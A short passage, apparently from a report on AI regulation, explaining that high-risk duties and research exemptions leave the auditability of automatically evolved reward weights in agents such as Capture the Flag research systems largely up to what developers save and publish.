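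These duties would not apply to many systems in this field. A research agent for Capture the Flag, for example, is not high-risk, and the Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research. The safety policies of the large AI developers focus on dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and none appears to require a full history of automatically chosen reward weights. So whether an outsider can audit an evolved reward depends mostly on what its developers save and publish.
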